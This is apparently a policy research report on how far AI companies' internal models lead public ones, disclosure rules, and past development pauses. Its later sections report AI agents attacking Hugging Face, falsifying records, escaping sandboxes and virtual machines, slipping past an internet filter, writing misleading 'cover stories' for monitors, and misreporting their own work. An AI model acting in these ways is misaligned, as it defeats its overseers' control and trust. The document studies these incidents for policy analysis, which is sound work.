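Mythos Preview is also the easiest model to trace from the laboratory to the public. Staff could start using an early version on 24 February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety. Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage Anthropic's systems, which it had not done with earlier models. The risk report it published that month discussed no model stronger than Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders learned about Mythos from an accidental data leak, which Nolan (2026) reported on 26 March in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*.

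| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff began using an early version | 0 |
| 26 March | The leak became public | 30 |
| 7 April | Selected partners got access | 42 |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone | 105 |

The lag of 105 days is only approximate, because Fable 5 is a successor to Mythos Preview. Public models may have matched Mythos Preview's general ability somewhat earlier, but in some fields they still had not done so by June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the model has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only trusted partners can use, but with extra safeguards. When these detect a request about cybersecurity, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Ordinary customers therefore got a new model that was roughly as good at hacking as the old one.

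Other lags have been longer or shorter. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release in March 2023, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* says OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. That was an early model trained to reason at length before answering. For GPT-5, only a minimum is known. METR received the model on 10 July 2025, 28 days before its release, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

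Redwood Research thinks competition now pushes companies to release models soon after they finish testing, so their employees learn about new capabilities only slightly before outsiders do. Mythos Preview was an exception, and there may be others. According to Daily Sabah's summary of a November Axios report, people at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

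### What three months are worth

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between September 2024 and June 2026 the best score rose by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a company whose internal model is *d* days ahead of the public has a lead of roughly

14 × *d* / 365 points.

Three months of progress corresponds to 3.5 points on Epoch's scale, and the 105 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 correspond to 4.0. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 3.5 points more than GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released 12 weeks earlier. A gain of this size is a clear but ordinary improvement, and it is smaller than the uncertainty in a single score, since Epoch's 90% range for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

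This conversion assumes steady progress, and progress has recently been faster. The trend line predicted a best score of about 168 for early November 2026. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, at the top of the range that the trend allowed. Fable 5 had scored 162.5 five months before. That is a rise of 11.5 points in 153 days, or 27 points a year. At that rate, 105 days of progress would add almost 8 points rather than 4. Two scores are too few to establish a new trend, but they show that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

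The index also measures publicly available models, so it shows a speed-up in a company's research only after the next release. If each internal model helps to build a better one, the company's lead in capability can grow even if the lag in days stays the same.

Some advances are sudden. When the first o1 models appeared in September 2024, the best scores had been rising by only 6 points a year, so a ten-month lag should have amounted to about 5 points. On the day of its release, o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the best earlier model on Epoch's list. Its gains were concentrated in certain fields, chiefly mathematics and programming, so its lead in those fields before release must have been larger than any average suggests.

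### Signs of a wider gap

OpenAI gave a rare look at its internal progress on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki reports the company's measurements of perplexity, which is low when a model predicts the next piece of an unfamiliar text well. On OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and the mathematical breakthroughs began with a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph includes the next internal model, which is clearly better than GPT-6.2.

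Nobody can convert that difference into points on Epoch's index. As thezvi also notes, perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet Epoch's score for GPT-5.2 is 27 points higher. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, and most of the improvement in those years came from later stages. The graph is therefore good evidence that OpenAI has a stronger unreleased model, but poor evidence of what that model can do.

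In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model that it calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for programming, agentic tasks and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions and a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. But Anthropic was less sure of its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

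Newspapers have made larger claims. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic as "reportedly far more capable" than the public ones. The claim comes from the same Axios report in November, which relied on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. The proofs support their account in mathematics. But "far more capable" doesn't specify the size of the gap, which could be one generation of models or three.

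Some researchers expect companies to hold back more of their models. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 people clearly addressed what AI companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Half expected the companies to keep these models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One participant predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it internal, and sell cheaper models trained on its answers.

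A model kept from the public may be only slightly ahead of rivals' models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Logan Graham, who leads its team for testing dangerous capabilities, expected other companies to release models with similar powers within 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Only four months later, OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities.

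### Has a company hidden human-level AI for years?

In January 2025, The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* set out a theory, which it called "pure speculation", that OpenAI had already built GPT-5 and was withholding it because the model was more valuable inside the company than on sale. The theory was reasonable, since companies do use large private models to train smaller public ones, but later events give it little support. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and it scored 150.0 on Epoch's index, against a trend value of 150.1 for that week. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also reports that OpenAI used less computing power for the first stage of GPT-5's training than for the same stage of its predecessor's.

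OpenAI could have released a weak model under that name and kept a far better one, but then it would have had to let competitors overtake it. Since 2023 the highest score on Epoch's index has passed back and forth among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and none of them has held it for long. A company that secretly had human-level AI could have stayed in front by releasing a slightly improved product whenever it liked.

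The company would also have needed the computing power years before anyone else. Transformer points out that even the richest AI companies need time to build data centres big enough to keep models growing at the old rate. Its employees would have had to keep quiet, too. Mythos leaked after a month. OpenAI kept the details of o1 private for most of a year, but Reuters was already reporting on o1's forerunner, a project called Q*, in November 2023. Companies can evidently hide what a model does for several months, but hiding for years that they have something extraordinary would be much harder, especially now that employees resign in public over safety.

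People also disagree about what counts as human-level AI. Axios reports that OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke of the arrival of artificial general intelligence in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. By their standard, the public could use such a system within days of hearing about it.

### Is the military decades ahead?

Cryptography offers a precedent for the idea that governments might be far ahead. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out public-key encryption by 1973, several years before academics published the main methods, and the agency kept this secret until 1997. The US National Security Agency knew about differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers, about 15 years before outsiders published it. But these discoveries needed a few brilliant people and very little equipment.

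Frontier AI needs an enormous amount of equipment. If power use grows in proportion to size, a secret copy of SpaceX's Colossus 2 would need about 1.4 GW, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Going back in time makes this much worse, because older chips are less efficient. At a 1.6-fold improvement each year, a project that had this much computing power ten years ago would have used

1.4 GW × 1.6¹⁰ ≈ 155 GW,

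or about a third of all the electricity that the United States consumes. Going back twenty years would multiply the figure by another 110.

A secret laboratory with much better algorithms could need less computing power. It would have had to find those algorithms without the huge experiments that companies now use to test their ideas, and without hiring so many leading researchers that outsiders noticed. Outsiders have noticed signs of secret research before, as in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission.

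Governments' known dealings with AI companies also fit badly with the idea that governments are decades ahead. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic let government organisations test Mythos Preview for dangers including hacking, weapons and loss of control. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have also given British and American testers unpublished versions of their safeguards to attack. According to Lawfare, an executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. On Epoch's trend, a month's head start amounts to little more than one point.

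The armed forces may well have AI capabilities that the public does not, and some of these could be both important and secret. In 2025, Anthropic announced versions of Claude for national security agencies, designed to refuse less often when they handle classified material. Agencies can combine such models with secret data and weapons, and a model without safeguards may be far better at hacking than the version on sale. It is also unclear how much governments do with their early access, because the administration has refused to release information about its testing arrangements. But any secret military capabilities of this kind would rest on models that companies built recently, not on better models that the military has had for twenty years.

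### What developers have to disclose

Most of what outsiders know about internal models comes from leaks and voluntary disclosures by companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have been fairly forthcoming. Much less is public about the best internal models at Google, Meta and xAI, and no company regularly reveals when its staff start using a new model or how much of its computing power that model gets.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require developers to publish a report on a model that they keep to themselves, because it treats a model as deployed only once somebody outside the company can use it. Developers must still assess the risk that their internal use of a model could cause a catastrophe, and large developers must send summaries of these assessments to the state, normally every three months. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so state officials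 might learn about a model like Mythos before the public does.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Charnock and colleagues include it among the laws that call for developers to report privately to regulators about internal use.

In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to write a report on each model, including how they use it to develop, supervise or evaluate other models. They send the report to the EU's AI Office when they put the model on the market. The AI Act exempts research and development before that point, so a model that never reaches the market might never need a report. It is unclear, though, when a model that engineers use every day stops being research.

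Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies which facts about internal use a developer has to report. They propose that developers report how their internal models differ from their public ones, what share of internal computing the internal models get, how long those models work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They would also report new test scores at each major update and at least every 90 days.

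Such a list would have exposed Mythos Preview only if developers had to report a new model as soon as staff began using it, because the model leaked 30 days after that point and was released to partners after 42. Publishing everything could also do harm. If a company announced that it had moved most of its chips to internal research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore let developers publish summaries and give the sensitive figures to regulators or auditors who have agreed to keep them secret.

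## If stronger systems already exist, is it pointless to press for restraint?

The secrecy objection has a true premise, since the leading companies' best internal models are some months ahead of the ones they sell. But people who make the objection tend to conclude that pressing for restraint is pointless without explaining why that follows. The explanation would depend on whether a company has the secret AI, a government has it, or someone has yet to build it.

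### Three versions of the objection

The simplest version is about companies. *Risk spectrum for undisclosed AGI development and deployment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a firm that "hits AGI but keeps it internal to avoid regulation, competition, or panic". As an argument against restraint, this becomes:

1. AI companies already have models that could do the harm campaigners fear.
2. Pressure cannot make a company lose an ability it already has.
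3. The danger depends only on whether the ability exists, not on who can use it or what the company builds next.
4. So pressing companies to hold back is pointless.

Hardly anyone states the third premise, but the argument fails without it. Defending it would require showing that the hidden models are already so powerful that their successors would add little danger. The report that inspired much of the recent talk about secret models does not claim this. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) writes that none of Anthropic's or OpenAI's internal models yet far surpasses people in virtually every field.

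Other people think a government has the secret AI. One anonymous commenter, discussing a report on AI's dangers that the US government had commissioned, concluded that "DARPA or a national lab have it" (DARPA is the Pentagon's research agency). The LessWrong post gives a chance of 20–25% to an outcome in which a state builds AGI and hides it behind weaker public models. The argument is then:

1. A government already has AI far beyond anything that companies have built.
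2. Campaigners cannot influence a programme they do not know about.
3. Nothing that companies do makes much difference to the danger, because the government's system is more powerful.
4. So pressing companies to hold back is pointless.

The LessWrong post bases its estimate on the fact that states already run secret AI programmes, but this doesn't show that they are ahead. CSET's *Beyond corporate promises*, from a think tank at Georgetown University, describes nearly the opposite situation, in which companies hold the critical information and frontier development is "relatively opaque to the government". Even if the commenter is right, a company that built a second such system and sold it to millions of people would add to the danger. Politics can still affect secret programmes. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid it from Congress partly because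 they feared that Congress would cut off the money.

The last version does not need any secret AI to exist yet. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* puts it in a slogan, "If it is outlawed, only outlaws will have it", and names China, North Korea, Iran, criminals and terrorists. *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly expects a pause to push research "underground, and to countries with looser regulations". In steps:

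1. If the companies that work openly stop, others will carry on in secret or in laxer countries.
2. Those others will reach the same capabilities about as soon.
3. They will be no more careful, and perhaps less.
4. So restraint changes who builds dangerous AI, but does not prevent or usefully delay it.

The second premise is the doubtful one. Suppose that companies working openly would reach a dangerous level of capability in two years, and that a secret project with far fewer chips would need five. Stopping the companies would then delay that capability by three years, even if the secret project never stopped. The objection could still succeed if the secret builders were so reckless that three more years of safety research could not make up for it, but that would need an argument beyond the slogan.

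Criminals and terrorists are a weaker example than China, because they could not afford a frontier training run. Mindplex suggests they might use leaked code. But a company would first have to build the dangerous system and fail to protect it, which is a reason to press companies harder.

Iraq, Libya and North Korea all ran secret nuclear weapons programmes while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but only North Korea ended up with a bomb. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that some countries might defy a ban on superintelligence, and says that governments should make evasion "difficult and costly". That is more realistic than making evasion impossible, though a single successful evasion would matter more than North Korea's did if the book is right about what superintelligence would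 do.

### From "it exists" to "pressure is pointless"

Even where a dangerous model already exists, the number of people who can use it matters. Suppose that one person in a million would use a model to attack a hospital's computers. If 500 employees have access, there is about a 0.05% chance that at least one of them would do so. If 100 million customers have access, there are probably about 100 who would. The employees may have a version with fewer safeguards, so the comparison understates the risk from them a little, but the difference is enormous. The more dangerous the hidden models are, the more people gain from their staying off the market, so anyone who believes that a company has a model able to cripple a country's networks should be grateful that the company has not released it.

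A company that already has a stronger unreleased model can still delay the next one. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, although it had other unreleased models throughout. He said that no security incident had caused the delay. According to the Argentine newspaper La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company says it has also moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Six weeks is a short delay, and Lifland estimates that such a postponement gains only days if other research continues, but that is a reason to ask for more.

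People can also press a company to restrict how it uses a model it already has. Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may help improve its successors is one such restriction, and OpenAI's decision to lock its own researchers out of a model after the Hugging Face attack was another.

### Restraint on release alone

The secrecy objection is much stronger against campaigners who ask only for releases to stop. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that a powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company. Thieves might steal it, employees might misuse it, or it might sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere in pursuit of goals nobody intended. Testing just before release is too late to prevent these harms, though it makes sense for cars and toys, which mostly endanger the people who buy them. METR points out that laboratories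 studying dangerous pathogens have to take strong security measures long before anyone has a product to sell.

Theft is the hardest of these risks to deal with afterwards. A company can take a model off the market or stop its staff from using it, but as long as the weights exist, someone can steal them. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) recounts how Hacktron, a security start-up, broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. Copying a frontier model's weights is presumably harder, but a government's hackers would also have far more time and money. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

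Withholding releases also widens the gap between what insiders and everyone else can use. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects companies to withhold models even without pressure. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't advance AI research, such as building safeguards against hostile users, dealing with lawyers and cloud companies, and training the model to make slides. Companies may also fear a public backlash if each new release threatens more jobs. As AI speeds up research, the leading company has less reason to release its models because it expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first.

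Faster progress makes any given delay matter more. At the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, a company that kept each model to itself for a year would leave its customers as far behind its staff as GPT-4 was behind GPT-5.2. *Model access for third parties* considers the effect on safety researchers outside the companies. It suggests that, if they got models three to six months late, the advantage AI gives insiders' research over theirs might grow from 2-fold to 60-fold. The larger figure assumes that AI's contribution to research will grow faster than exponentially. Nobody knows whether it will, but outsiders would be at a serious disadvantage long before the gap reached 60-fold.

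### Release sooner, or restrain the work inside?

Patel's remedy is to make companies release their models sooner. He would add a condition to Amodei's proposed waiting period that no model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time to add safeguards, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton similarly proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own research and development.

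Patel's main argument is that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building the next one. He compares a company that disagrees to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park but leaves it at home with the baby. If a company's monitoring cannot catch a model helping a customer make a bioweapon, he doubts it would catch a group of agents planting faults in the next model's training data.

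This is convincing about models that might act against their makers, but less so about models that people might misuse. A company's engineers are not trying to make a bioweapon, but some members of the public might spend weeks trying to trick a model into helping them make one. A perfectly obedient model could therefore be safe for staff to use but dangerous to release. Patel partly allows for this by letting companies release a version with safeguards, as Anthropic did when it sold Fable 5 and kept Mythos 5 for trusted partners. But then the public tests a different version from the one staff use. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, keep ordinary customers from learning much about how Mythos 5 behaves when hacking. A company impatient to use a model in its own research would also have a new reason to rush the safeguards.

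Kokotajlo wants openness without a general release. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, he writes that he used to think openness was bad for humanity because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would find out what American companies were doing even if the American public did not. He notes that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

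His fear is that a few dozen people will decide whether the most powerful AI is trustworthy, while they are in a hurry and have every reason to believe that it is. He suggests three ways to let others check:

- When a model reaches an agreed score, the company publishes its best internal results on every important test.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers get closely monitored access to every model that the company still uses internally.
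- The company publishes a safety case, an explanation of why it thinks it is not endangering the public, and lets its employees criticise it openly.

Kokotajlo's plan would not give terrorists the weights. He concedes that some bad actors would learn about new capabilities sooner, but thinks 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into checking the models. That multiple is a guess, and 10,000 accounts would be hard to protect from spies. Still, his plan handles easily misused models better than Patel's does.

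Amodei would rather restrain development than releases. His plan covers the period before release, which a rule about releases misses, because embedded evaluators would check "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. But it leaves the public dependent on a small group of evaluators, and Mowshowitz writes on TheZvi that Anthropic and OpenAI are not giving them the full access an employee has, in order to protect intellectual property. Without access to the most valuable research, evaluators can say little about how fast it is progressing.

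These plans can be combined. A law could make a company wait before using a new model in research, and require it to let thousands of outsiders study the model in the meantime.

### Mythos Preview: time to patch

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows how delaying a release can make people safer. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, an ability that helps attackers break in but also helps defenders fix the flaws first. Anthropic first gave it to roughly 50 partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*.

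Suppose defenders need 60 days to find and repair a flaw with the model's help, and attackers can exploit it within a day. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers have 59 days to use the flaw, but they have none if defenders get the model 60 days earlier. Anthropic's partners had a 63-day head start before the company released Fable 5, and even then its safeguards kept the new hacking abilities from ordinary customers.

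The head start was probably worth less than this suggests. RubicOnline (2026), a student news site, reports that the security firm AISLE ran flaws from Anthropic's announcement through eight small, cheap models, and that all eight detected them. Recognising a flaw that someone else has found is much easier than searching millions of lines of code for it, so the test suggests only that some attackers could have found some of the same flaws without Mythos. Many organisations are also slow to install repairs. The method works only where defenders can fix things quickly. Amodei warned in June that biological risks might soon follow those to computer networks, and nobody can protect a population against a new disease in 63 days.

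### Hugging Face: a danger inside the company

The attack on Hugging Face shows that a model can do harm before its developer releases it. At least one of the models involved had never been on sale, so keeping it from the public did not protect Hugging Face. OpenAI's supervision did not help much either, since Hugging Face noticed the attack first.

Releasing the model earlier would not necessarily have prevented the attack. But suppose a company withholds a model for a year because it cannot stop customers from misusing it, and meanwhile lets the model write code and prepare training data for its successor. If the model falsifies records, as some of OpenAI's agents did, the company has to discover this by itself, and each month gives the model more opportunities to pass the fault on. The company may not find the fault by reading the model's reasoning. Mills's sources say that the most advanced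 internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. In that case, delaying the release makes the situation more dangerous unless the company also stops using the model or lets outsiders examine it.

Anthropic's current rules allow it to use stronger models internally than the public has. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse, with no fixed date. After its 14-day wait, a new Claude could therefore be helping to build its successor months before the public finds out what it can do.

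## Has pressure ever made AI developers hold back?

AI developers have held models back about ten times since 2019, usually for days or weeks. A company may have its own reasons to wait, so a delay counts as a success for outside pressure only if the company would probably have carried on without that pressure. By that test, the clearest success is an order that the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic in June 2026. Most of the other delays followed an accident or a worrying test result inside the company, and no protest is known to have caused a delay.

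### GPT-2 and the 2023 letter

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. It said people might use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full weights in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. No campaign had asked for this nine-month delay. Holding back gains little time when outsiders can repeat the work cheaply. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published a copy of about the same size, which they had trained with roughly $50,000 worth of computing.

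The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 put far more pressure on developers, and no company complied. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting an early draft of the letter. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2, and Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI.

### Hunger strikes and marches

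On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Michaël Trazzi began a shorter hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices a few days after Reichstadter started. UnHerd reports that several news sites covered the strikes, but neither company responded.

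Trazzi then turned to marches. In March 2026 nearly 200 people walked between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. A second march on 11 July drew about 400. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reported that the companies had not directly answered the group's demand for a conditional pause. The campaign's website cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who replied "I think so" when a Bloomberg journalist asked him about a collective pause in January. He said this before either march, and it did not commit his company to anything. After the July march, Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026) described companies as "showing no signs of slowing down".

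The chief executives endorsed pacing on 12 September. Five days later, only dozens of people marched, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). Trazzi told reporters that the US government had already rebuffed industry leaders' requests to be regulated, so this time the marchers took their demands to City Hall.

Protests grew again in November, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. On 9 November police arrested five people who had blocked an entrance to its Manhattan offices, though these protesters mainly feared a financial crash, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. On 19 November, the day trading began, about 100 people gathered at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, and police arrested four.

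Elliot Callender began a new hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 23 November. Callender wants Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and warn customers that AI "might kill everyone". The strike is meant to put pressure on the company through publicity. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes Callender as saying that going without food for more than 40 days "would be bad press for Anthropic".

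Barrientos reports in *Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic Hits Day Three* that Anthropic had not answered Callender by the third day of the hunger strike, although it had told AFP that it had not yet reached recursive self-improvement. That statement is hard to reconcile with the documents for its share sale. In those documents, Anthropic told investors that its technology had passed a threshold that calls for precautions against self-improvement, Davis reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*.

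No chief executive has made the full promise the marchers asked for. Anthropic has offered to lengthen its waiting period if competitors do the same, but that covers much less.

### An order from the Commerce Department

Anthropic chose on its own to limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Campaigners had little chance to press for this because they had learned of the model from a leak less than two weeks earlier.

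On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released the model's successor, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It said users might be able to get round the models' safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way to do this with Fable. Anthropic thought the flaw was less serious than the government did, but it complied. American export law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so the company had to cut off its own foreign employees too. Both models went offline for users worldwide.

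The department let selected American organisations have Mythos 5 back from 28 June and lifted the controls two days later. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, after 19 days. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the company had agreed to look for security risks in the two models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for releasing these and future models. Those promises continue after the order's end and may prove more important than the 19-day interruption.

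OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the last week of June but, at the government's request, gave it only to "a small group of trusted partners". It warned that such oversight should not become normal, and Altman said he did not like the idea of the government picking the customers. The Straits Times reported on 28 July that the government had since reversed its orders to both companies.

Outside pressure clearly caused Anthropic to withdraw its models in June. The company had just put them on sale, disagreed with the government about the flaw and lost money by withdrawing them. But the government was worried about misuse by foreigners and did not share the campaigners' wish to slow the race. The order stopped people from using two finished models, but Anthropic could continue training. Critics complained that the order gave Chinese developers of open-weight models time to catch up.

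### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that could execute code or reach the internet. It then let the work resume case by case. Separately, OpenAI suspended staff use of an experimental model that kept looking for ways out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in. For example, the model posted to the public code site GitHub after OpenAI had told it to use only Slack. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that staff got limited access again once OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses.

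OpenAI announced a larger pause on 18 August. For two weeks it halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for dangerous capabilities.

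Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, and that better security had caused significant delays. Altman said OpenAI would "act unilaterally" until the industry agreed on shared standards, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

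Sanders had written to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg a week before the announcement to demand that they stop developing AI. The dates make it doubtful that his letter caused the slowdown. The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами* notes that OpenAI would not say exactly when the slowdown began. But if the two weeks were already over on 18 August, as OpenAI's wording suggests, the pause had begun by 4 August, about a week before Sanders wrote.

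Sceptics wondered whether safety was the real reason for the pause. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes internet users who suspected marketing, or who feared that companies would learn to blame safety whenever a training run went badly. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a pause is really about safety. The article adds that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's revenue, which had grown by 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. But a company in that position has good reason not to delay its products. Altman said the pause would affect later models and that the next one was still coming soon. That model, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September.

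On 20 September another accident led to a broader pause. OpenAI had asked an agent to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned useless results, the agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filter that blocked internet addresses. OpenAI stopped that training run and abandoned the model for good. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had closed the gap and attacked its own system to look for others. In its report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company admits that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

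Training restarted on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most 11 days, and less for any work that OpenAI stopped only after the first run. Frontier models now train without internet access. OpenAI had its own agents test the new arrangements, and they found ways to escape the virtual machines that confined them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company says it has fixed those flaws.

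OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it used outside tools without asking permission. OpenAI will build later models from the same base, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business. That description is fair, because customers do not want an agent that lies about its work. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers liked.

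### The White House Accord

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused. They were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed, among other things, to make sure their models do not hack into computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reported models getting beyond their test environments.

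Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) presents the accord as a retreat. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials could examine frontier models before release. The accord leaves most of the checking to the companies and the auditors they hire.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will introduce internal controls, which must meet minimum standards by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date.

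The accord has not made anyone delay a model, but it could help later pressure work. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, directors or a court would have better evidence than the company's own account.

### Asking a court to stop development

Four nonprofits went further on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want a judge to forbid each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model, which would be a pause with no fixed end.

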